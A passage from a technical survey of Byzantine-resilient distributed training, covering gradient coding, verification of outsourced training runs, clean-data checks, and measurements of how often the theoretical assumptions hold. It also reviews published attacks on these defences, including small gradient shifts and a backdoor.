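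Later schemes assign tasks so that even attackers who know the assignment can corrupt only a limited share. *ByzShield* (2020) does this with expander graphs, which spread any small set of workers over many different tasks. Aspis, the method of Konstantinidis and colleagues, creates one task for every possible set of r workers. With seven workers and r = 3, there are 35 tasks, and every two workers share five. Honest workers always agree, so a worker that disagrees with more than b others must be Byzantine. Attackers can avoid detection by colluding to limit their disagreements, but then they corrupt fewer gradients.

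Aspis needs large batches because the number of tasks grows quickly, reaching 19,600 with 50 workers and r = 3. Some gradients may remain false, so its convergence proof again assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that the data come from a single distribution.

#### Letting the server settle disagreements

A server that can compute a few gradients itself can get the exact result from fewer copies of each gradient. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of copies from 2b + 1 to b + 1, enough to guarantee only one honest copy of each gradient.

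Suppose three workers, two of them Byzantine, each compute the same eight gradients and report the sum. If two workers report different sums, the server asks both for the sum of the first four gradients. If their answers differ, it next splits the first four, and otherwise the last four. It continues until one disputed gradient remains, computes that gradient itself, and removes any worker whose value was wrong. After at most two disputes, the remaining workers agree, and their sum is correct because one of them is honest. With a million gradients, each dispute takes 20 halvings.

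Extra copies reduce the server's work. With b Byzantine workers and b + u copies of each gradient, at least u copies are honest, so the server can reject any answer that fewer than u workers return. Each gradient the server computes itself then exposes at least u attackers, so it needs to compute at most b/u gradients per round, rounded down. For ten Byzantine workers, the server could use 11 copies and compute up to ten gradients per round, 15 copies and compute up to two, or 21 copies and compute none. Hofmeister and colleagues prove that this trade-off is the best possible when the server divides workers into groups with identical tasks. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran, 2025) extends the approach to arbitrary tasks, where the server needs every individual result and not just a sum.

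If the same workers remain Byzantine throughout, the server can permanently exclude those it exposes. It then computes at most b gradients in total during training.

### Checking a whole training run

The same search for the first disagreement works when a client hires outside companies to train an entire model. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole job to two or more providers and uses a referee with little computing power to settle disputes. The result is correct if at least one provider is honest.

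1. During training, each provider saves the model at intervals and computes a *hash* of each saved copy, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the model changes. The referee compares the hashes and finds the first interval in which the providers diverged.
2. The providers repeat that interval with more frequent hashes until only one training step remains in dispute.
3. They send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
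4. If they agree on its inputs but not its output, the referee performs that one operation itself and rejects the provider whose answer is wrong.

With 20 saved models at each level, the providers repeat less than 6% of training. The referee needs about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. None of this depends on the loss or the training algorithm. But Verde checks only that a provider followed the client's instructions, so it doesn't detect poisoned examples in the client's own data.

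Honest providers must also get identical results down to the last bit, which ordinary software doesn't ensure. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different processors add numbers in different orders. DRACO's majority vote has the same problem. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes every processor add in the same order, but with it, training a language model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on one processor and 374% longer on another with less memory. With two providers, training therefore took between 3.3 and 9.5 times as much total processor time as ordinary training.

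The library supports only 32-bit numbers and one processor per provider. Large models need many processors and often use lower precision, so the tested system could not verify their training.

Cryptographic proofs need no second provider, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation it verifies. Proving one training step of a network with 125 million parameters takes about 15 minutes. Proof-of-Learning, which requires less computation, repeats only the parts of training in which the weights changed most. It assumes that honest training changes the weights by small amounts, and researchers have demonstrated practical attacks against it.

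A client could instead repeat a random sample of steps, but this might miss short attacks. El Mhamdi and colleagues did lasting damage to a network in 50 rounds. Checking 1% of steps would catch such an attack only about 40% of the time, while checking 10% would catch it more than 99% of the time.

### Training steps that are easy to check

Checking a gradient usually takes as much work as computing it. In evolutionary search, each worker adds random changes to the current model and looks for one that lowers the loss. Checking such a change is much easier than finding it. *Byzantine-Resilient Learning Beyond Gradients* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to train without a server.

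When a worker finds a change that lowers the loss, it broadcasts the short random seed that generated the change. The others regenerate the change from the seed and run the model forward once to check the loss, so a Byzantine worker can't make honest workers accept a false claim about the loss. A standard protocol delivers the proposals to all honest workers in the same order, so they all adopt the same valid change.

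This works only if every worker has all the training data and computes exactly the same loss for the same model. The paper also assumes a Lipschitz loss, which it calls "smooth" although such a loss can have kinks. It uses this assumption only to compare its measure of optimality with the resilience that Blanchard and colleagues defined for Krum. The check works for any loss, even when the model has no usable gradients.

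Attackers can still choose which valid improvements to propose, such as tiny ones that slow training or ones that lower the training loss but make the model behave badly on other inputs. The paper also describes the margin ν as a minimum improvement, but its acceptance condition allows any change whose new loss is below the old loss plus ν. With a positive ν, attackers could raise the loss slightly at every step. Subtracting ν instead of adding it would fix this.

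Random search is also very slow for large models. If the loss curves equally in all d directions, a random step of the best length typically lowers it by about 1/d as much as a good gradient step. Training a model with a million parameters would therefore take roughly a million times as many steps. Kucharavy and colleagues give proofs and pseudocode but no experiments.

#### Estimating gradients from loss values

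Other *zeroth-order* methods also use only loss values, but they estimate a slope from the difference between two values, which again requires assumptions about the loss's shape. For an L-smooth loss, the slope measured over a distance δ is wrong by at most Lδ/2. For |x|, which is not smooth at 0, the measured slope between −0.01 and 0.09 is 0.8, while the true slope at −0.01 is −1, so a step based on the estimate would move away from the minimum.

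*Zeroth-order Algorithms for Distributed Online Optimization against Byzantine Edge Attacks* (Liu, Tang and Mei, 2025), for example, assumes convex, differentiable losses with bounded gradients, although its machines never compute a gradient. It studies networks in which attackers alter messages on some of the links. Certain links are known to be safe, and a machine accepts a model from any other link only if each parameter lies within the range of that parameter's values in the models received over safe links. Here too, the defence relies on something attackers can't alter, in this case safe links that connect all the machines over time.

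### Clean data on the server

A server with a few clean examples can check whether each update lowers the loss on them, without asking workers to share their data. Suppose the loss is x²/2, the model is at x = 1 and the step size is 0.1. An honest gradient of 1 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405, while a reversed gradient raises it to 0.605. Even if nine of ten workers send the reversed gradient, the server can identify the honest one, because it tests each update on its own examples instead of relying on the majority.

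Konstantinidis and colleagues describe two such methods. Zeno ranks updates by their estimated effect on the loss and by their length, and ByGARS gives workers reputation scores based on an extra dataset. A third method, FLTrust, gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to a gradient computed on the server's clean data.

Zeno can tolerate a Byzantine majority, but Konstantinidis and colleagues note that this requires strict assumptions about smoothness and gradient noise. One reason is that if the loss has a kink, even an exact gradient step can raise the loss, so an honest update can fail Zeno's test.

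The server's clean examples are only a sample, so their gradient is noisy. If the server has m examples from the same distribution as the workers' data, their gradient differs from the true one by about σ/√m, which is 0.2 when σ = 2 and m = 100. Once the true gradient is shorter than this difference, attackers who know the examples can send updates that pass the server's test but raise the true loss. A server that trained on its clean examples alone would have an error of about the same size, so the workers may add little against a worst-case majority of attackers.

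Even with an honest majority, the test can fail in practice, as Zeno's did under several attacks in the experiments of Allen-Zhu and colleagues.

### When an exact answer is possible with private data

If workers keep their data and the server has none of its own, the server can find the exact best model only if the best model for all n − b honest workers is also the best model for any n − 2b of them. Gupta and Vaidya described this property of the honest workers' losses in 2020, and it is called *2b-redundancy* in the notation used here.

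To see why this is necessary, suppose that two of ten workers are Byzantine. Let w be the best model for the eight honest workers, and suppose that six of them, as a group, have a different best model, v. The two Byzantine workers can report losses that are lowest at v. The server then can't distinguish this case, where the right answer is w, from one where those two workers are honest along with the six and the right answer is v, so no algorithm can be right in both cases.

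The property is also sufficient if the server has unlimited computing power and knows each worker's reported loss. In this example, the server searches for eight workers such that every six of them have the same best model. The honest workers are one such set. Any other such set contains at least six honest workers, so its best model is also best for all the honest workers. The search needs neither convexity nor smoothness, but the server has to find the global minimum for up to 45 sets of eight workers and the 28 sets of six within each. For non-convex losses, finding even one of these minima can be intractable.

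This property is why kinks helped in an earlier example. When six honest workers have the loss x²/2 and two have (x − 1)²/2, the best model for all eight is 0.25, but the best model for the first six is 0. 2b-redundancy therefore fails. If the losses are |x| and |x − 1| instead, any six of the eight workers include at least four with |x|, so their best model is always 0.

DRACO creates a similar overlap by copying data. If 2b + 1 workers hold each example, any n − 2b workers together hold at least one copy of every example. Liu, Tang and Mei report that Zhu and colleagues prove exact convergence in networks without a server, under a comparable condition on the losses and a condition on how the workers are connected.

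If workers each have enough data from the same distribution, their losses are nearly the same, so they come close to 2b-redundancy without copying anything. Zhang, Qian and colleagues use this similarity to identify Byzantine machines in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026). After a warm-up with an existing defence, each machine compares its neighbours' gradients, cuts off the neighbours whose gradients look false, and continues with ordinary training. With high probability, this removes the error floor even for non-convex losses. However, the paper models Byzantine machines as having data from a different distribution, and detection takes place only once, so an attacker that behaved honestly until then could avoid exclusion.

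### Costs and remaining assumptions

In a data centre, one organisation often owns the data and has the resources to repeat computations. Phones cannot share their data, so they cannot use most of the exact methods. The main practical alternative is to use clean data held on the server, but the guarantees for this approach again depend on assumptions about the loss.

| Approach | Extra computation | Who needs the data | What it still assumes |
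|---|---|---|---|
| DRACO | 2b + 1 times the gradients | Server, which gives copies to workers | At most b Byzantine workers, identical honest results |
| Fewer copies, with server checks | b + 1 times the gradients, plus up to b on the server per round | As for DRACO | As for DRACO |
| DETOX | Gradients multiplied by a factor of order log b | As for DRACO | Random groups, few attackers, bounded noise, smoothness for convergence |
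| Verde | 3.3 to 9.5 times in tests with a billion parameters | Client and every provider | One honest provider, identical honest results |
| Evolutionary search | One check per worker for each proposal, and many more steps | Every worker | Identical loss values, a reliable protocol for ordering messages |
| Zeno | Tests of every update on the server | Server needs clean examples, workers keep their own data | Smoothness, bounded noise, representative clean examples |
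| Exhaustive search | Infeasible except for small problems | Workers reveal their losses but not necessarily their data | 2b-redundancy |

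## How well do the guarantees predict the training of neural networks?

Robust aggregation takes far less computation than checking every gradient, but its guarantees hold only if noise, heterogeneity and curvature stay within certain limits. Some of these quantities can be measured while a network trains. When researchers measured them for the earliest defences, the noise condition failed at almost every step, and attackers could exploit this. Later theorems don't need that condition, and they predict fairly well which changes help, but not how accurate the trained network will be.

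### Measuring the noise condition

Krum's original proof requires the variance of an honest gradient to be less than 1/η² times the squared length of the true gradient, where η depends on n and b. A similar result for the coordinate-wise median requires this variance to be less than 1/(n − b) times the squared length. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2020) compared both limits with the variance measured in 400 training runs under attack. The last two rows of the table follow from the formulas.

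| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One hidden layer of 100 ReLU units | Four convolutional and two fully connected layers |
| Workers | 51, of which 12 or 24 Byzantine | 25, of which 5 or 11 Byzantine |
| Images per gradient | 83 | 50 |
| Krum's limit on variance / squared gradient | 1/550 or 1/31,000 | 1/127 or 1/3,400 |
| The median's limit | 1/39 or 1/27 | 1/20 or 1/14 |

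In 394 of the 400 runs, Krum's condition never held. In the other six, all on CIFAR-10, it held for at most four of 3,000 steps. The variance was often 10 to 100 times too large. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of images, so a worker on CIFAR-10 would have needed to compute each gradient from 500 to 5,000 of the 50,000 training images instead of 50.

The condition is sufficient for the proof, but training can still succeed without it. On the digits, the condition did not hold in any run, yet Bulyan combined with worker momentum lost only about 1% accuracy with 12 Byzantine workers.

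### False updates inside the honest spread

Attackers' false values are harder to detect when the noise in honest workers' gradients is large relative to the true gradient. Suppose the true gradient for one parameter is 0.1 and honest workers' values have a standard deviation of 1. A false value of −0.9 is one standard deviation below the mean, and if the noise is Gaussian, about 16% of honest values are even lower. But a server that uses this value moves the parameter in the wrong direction, and attackers can send it in every round.

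Krum is especially vulnerable. If each of d parameters has variance σ², the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2dσ². If a false vector differs from the honest mean by σ in every parameter, its squared distance from each honest vector is also about 2dσ², so it is as close to the honest vectors as they are to one another. If the attackers send several identical copies, the false vector's Krum score improves further.

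In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) measured the damage such shifts could do. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 59.6% accuracy without attackers. They then made about 20% of 51 workers Byzantine and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation.

| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Approximate accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean (a variant that keeps the values nearest the median) | 45% | 33% |
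| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Plain averaging did best because the attackers contributed only a fifth of the average and so shifted it by 0.2 standard deviations. The robust rules discarded honest vectors and kept false ones. With Krum, 5% Byzantine workers were enough to cut accuracy by a third. The attackers didn't need to see the honest workers' messages, because all workers drew data from the same distribution and the attackers could estimate the spread from their own data.

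One reviewer of the paper, in the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published, asked whether its message was a tautology, since it showed defences failing outside their own assumptions. The measurements above weaken this objection because they suggest that the assumptions almost never hold, even on easy tasks. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, Baruch and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with a different experiment.

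### What later defences changed

These failures occurred in older defences, since those that Baruch and colleagues tested treated every round separately. The main remedy was worker momentum. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that it raised accuracy in every setting except one, in which Krum faced a gradient-reversing attack with almost half the workers Byzantine. The gains ranged from 5% on the digits to 50% on CIFAR-10 with the median. The same researchers extended the tests to six defences and 736 configurations. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021) reports that momentum recovered at least 20% accuracy in more than 60% of the cases where attacks had done serious damage.

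Later proofs, based on the robustness coefficient κ, allow noise of any size relative to the gradient, but the error floor is higher if workers don't use momentum. The measurements therefore undermine the theorems of 2017 and 2018 much more than the later ones.

The later theorems predict results better when an experiment meets their assumptions more closely. Ruan and colleagues built a one-parameter problem that meets them exactly, with an aggregation rule that always makes the largest error κ permits. As predicted, the final error grew with B², and a larger κ reduced the range of B² for which training worked. On real networks, the results matched the predictions only qualitatively.

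Centered clipping shows how a theorem can improve without making a defence easier to use. Farhadkhani and colleagues objected that the original proof covers only small Byzantine fractions and that the algorithm needs to know the variance of the gradients in advance. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, prove a finite κ for any Byzantine fraction δ below one half:

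κ = 4δ / (1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))).

This is 1 at δ = 10%, a large improvement on the original bound, but 79 at δ = 40%. The proof also sets the clipping length from the distance between the server's current estimate and the honest mean. The server doesn't know that distance, so it has to estimate the clipping length.

In their experiments, centered clipping broke down when attackers sent very large vectors, especially if honest workers held very different data or many workers were Byzantine. In their example, ten honest workers send vectors scattered around (0, 0), and nine Byzantine workers send vectors near (10, 10). Clipping pulls the estimate away from the honest mean even if the server starts there. This is consistent with the theory, because no rule can have a κ below 9 when nine of 19 workers are Byzantine.

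Their alternative ignores vectors beyond the threshold instead of shortening them, and it did better than other rules in most of their tests. It works well against distant vectors, but the shifts that Baruch and colleagues used stay within the spread of the honest vectors, so a distance threshold alone would not exclude them.

### Smoothness along the training path

A ReLU network's loss has no global smoothness constant L, so no measurement can confirm the smoothness assumption as the theorems state it. The motivation for (L₀, L₁)-smoothness is a weaker claim, that curvature along the path of ordinary training often grows in proportion to the gradient norm.

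If curvature grows with the gradient, a step size that is safe in one region can be too large in another. Suppose the curvature is 1 + 10‖∇F(w)‖. Where the gradient has length 0.1, the curvature is 2 and a step size of 0.5 is safe. Where it has length 5, the curvature is 51 and the step size should be about 0.02. A server that chose its step size in the first region would take steps 25 times too long in the second, and attackers have an incentive to push the model there. Measurements from honest training can't rule out this problem, because they cover only the regions that honest training visits.

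Common network designs can also break the link between curvature and gradient. The CIFAR-10 network of El-Mhamdi and colleagues uses batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. Halving the weights just before such a layer leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the software, but doubles the gradient with respect to those weights and quadruples the curvature. As the weights shrink, the curvature eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the gradient.

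Practical step sizes are also much larger than the proofs allow. The momentum theorem of Ruan and colleagues requires 1 − β to exceed 30γL. For CIFAR-10, El-Mhamdi and colleagues used β = 0.99 and a penalty on large weights that adds at least 0.01 to the curvature in every direction. L is therefore at least 0.01 wherever the rest of the loss is flat, so the theorem allows γ to be at most about 0.03. Their larger step size corresponds to γ = 1, because their momentum sums gradients instead of averaging them. Momentum still helped, so it can help well beyond the theorem's limit.

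Some consequences of smoothness do appear in practice. If the gradient is Lipschitz around the path, shorter steps keep successive gradients more similar, so momentum should be more effective at lowering the ratio of noise to gradient. On CIFAR-10, this ratio fell visibly when El-Mhamdi and colleagues cut the step size tenfold halfway through training. On the digits with 24 Byzantine workers, cutting the step size from 0.5 to 0.02 weakened the attack of Baruch and colleagues against every rule tested, though it didn't have the same effect on the reversed-gradient attack.

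They also measured how closely each new gradient aligned with earlier ones. The alignment was positive and grew for about a dozen steps, then fluctuated between positive and negative. On a straight path, momentum with β = 0.99 would lower the ratio of variance to squared gradient about 200-fold. Real paths turn too soon to get the full reduction.

### Does the theory exaggerate the threat?

Most experiments let attackers control between 10% and almost 50% of the workers, and many let them see every message the honest workers send. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that attacks on federated learning are much less effective when only a realistic share of devices is compromised.

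If attackers control 0.1% of phones and the server samples 100 phones per round, about 90% of rounds contain no Byzantine worker. If the server also shortens every message to a maximum length τ, one false message among 100 shifts the average by at most τ/50, and the average shift over many rounds is at most 0.002τ. The effect of the reversed-gradient attack in the experiments of El-Mhamdi and colleagues also depended heavily on the number of Byzantine workers. With five out of 25, the attack had almost no effect on CIFAR-10, but with 11 it reduced Krum to about 10% accuracy, the level of guessing.

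Worst-case theory doesn't necessarily contradict this. If one worker in 1,000 is Byzantine, the bound that Wang, Sheng and colleagues prove for centered clipping gives a κ of about 0.0043, so the error is at most 6.5% of G with exact gradients and B = 0. For the geometric median, the proven κ is about 4, so the error bound is 2G. Much of the pessimism in the bounds for small Byzantine fractions therefore comes from particular rules and their analyses.

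Defenders of the Byzantine model can reply that it is meant to cover attacks nobody has thought of yet. Krum and Bulyan withstood the attacks known when they were designed, then failed a year or two later against attacks that made small shifts to the gradients. Experiments with realistic fractions of compromised machines estimate the harm from known attacks, while a worst-case theorem limits the harm from every attack that fits its assumptions. The realistic fraction also depends on the system. In a cluster of 20 machines, a single compromised machine is already 5%, the share at which Krum lost a third of its accuracy in the tests of Baruch and colleagues. The argument for small fractions is convincing for a service with millions of phones, provided that attackers can't cheaply register fake ones.

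### When a low training loss is not enough

Many of the guarantees limit the loss on the honest workers' training data, but users need a model that works on new data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues study the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data in *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks* (2025). They call a training method ε-*uniformly stable* if replacing one honest data point changes the expected loss on any example by at most ε. The expected gap is then also at most ε.

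In *data poisoning*, a worker follows the protocol but an attacker has corrupted its data. According to earlier theory, data poisoning and Byzantine attacks raise the training loss by similar amounts, yet experiments often showed lower test accuracy under Byzantine attacks than under data poisoning.

Suppose each honest worker has m data points, and the loss on every point is L-smooth, μ-strongly convex and has slope at most C. With steps of at most 1/L, gradient descent and SGD with a robust rule satisfy

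ε ≤ (2C²/μ) · (1/((n − b)m) + A).

A is zero without attackers and √κ with Byzantine workers. With b poisoned workers, it falls to b/(n − b) if the server uses the SMEA rule, which finds the set of n − b gradients with the smallest maximum variance in any direction and averages them. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, γT replaces 1/μ, so the bound grows with every round. The table gives A for SMEA with 20 workers.

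| Misbehaving workers | Byzantine | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 2.29 | 0.43 |

With 1,000 data points per worker, the other term is below 0.0001, so A dominates, and collecting more data doesn't reduce A. But the Byzantine bound soon becomes uninformative. In the bounded region that these assumptions require, the losses of any two models on the same example differ by at most 2C²/μ, so once A reaches 1, the bound adds nothing to that limit.

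The instability arises when a robust rule selects different workers in two training runs whose data differ in one point. If the loss is convex and smooth, a short step along the average gradient never moves the two models further apart, but a step along the robust rule's output can. For example, suppose SMEA keeps two of three workers' values. If the workers send −1, 0 and 1.01, it keeps −1 and 0 and returns their average, −0.5. If they send −1.01, 0 and 1, it returns 0.5. Changes of 0.01 in the inputs have moved the output by 1. Byzantine workers can do more harm than poisoned ones because they can choose new messages in every round to drive the models apart.

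Boudou and colleagues prove that the poisoning bound is of the right order. For Byzantine workers, their direct evidence is a numerical experiment with 15 workers and five steps of gradient descent. In it, a specially designed Byzantine attack caused more instability than the best possible poisoning attack, and the difference grew with the number of attackers. The experiment shows a gap between the two kinds of attack in that example, but there is still no general proof that the Byzantine bound is tight.

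The results for smooth non-convex losses are only upper bounds, and they cover SGD with steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t. With one natural choice of steps and a fixed number of rounds, quadrupling the data per worker halves the Byzantine bound but divides the poisoning bound for the trimmed mean by four. Because both are upper bounds, this difference doesn't prove that one attack is worse than the other. The results also assume that the loss on every data point is smooth, which rules out ReLU networks.

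They suggest using cryptographic proofs to check that a worker computed its message from data it had committed to in advance. Such proofs would limit a Byzantine worker to poisoning its data, but they require an enormous amount of computation for large networks.

A network with good test accuracy can still have a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attackers. Baruch and colleagues trained one into their CIFAR-10 network despite the trimmed mean. The network gave the attackers' chosen label to 81% of images with the pattern, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 59.6% to 55.6%. A bound on F can't rule out a backdoor, because the honest workers' data need not contain the pattern.

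### The scale of current tests

In 2019, another NeurIPS reviewer complained that three models on small datasets were far too few to validate the attack of Baruch and colleagues. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues wrote in *AGGREGATHOR* that DRACO was then the only Byzantine-resilient method tested in a realistic distributed environment.

Many tests are still small. In 2026, Ruan and colleagues used 17 workers and trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and Wang, Sheng and colleagues used the same datasets plus Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The larger network that Ruan and colleagues trained, ResNet-20, has only about 270,000 parameters. Malinovsky and colleagues ran one of the larger recent tests, using Muon and AdamW to train a language model with 38 million parameters, but widely used language models have billions.

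It isn't clear whether larger models would be easier or harder to defend. If every parameter has the same noise, the total variance grows with the number of parameters, but the squared length of the gradient may grow as well. To find out, researchers would have to remeasure the ratio of variance to squared gradient length, the disagreement between workers, and the curvature at the larger scale.

The standard attacks are wrong labels, reversed gradients and small consistent shifts. A successful attack proves that a defence has a weakness, but a defence may also survive only because the attackers chose badly. In the Muon experiments, attackers who could choose among four messages in each round did far more harm than those using the standard attacks.

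Reported accuracies can also overstate how well a defence works. Baruch et al. and El-Mhamdi et al. both report the highest test accuracy reached during training, but a server without clean test data could not tell when that peak occurred.

One advantage of small tests is that researchers can run many of them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues repeated each configuration five times, and their 440 runs took about 24 hours in total on one computer with two graphics cards. Few research groups could afford even a handful of runs with a model of several billion parameters, so most would have to leave some attacks untested.
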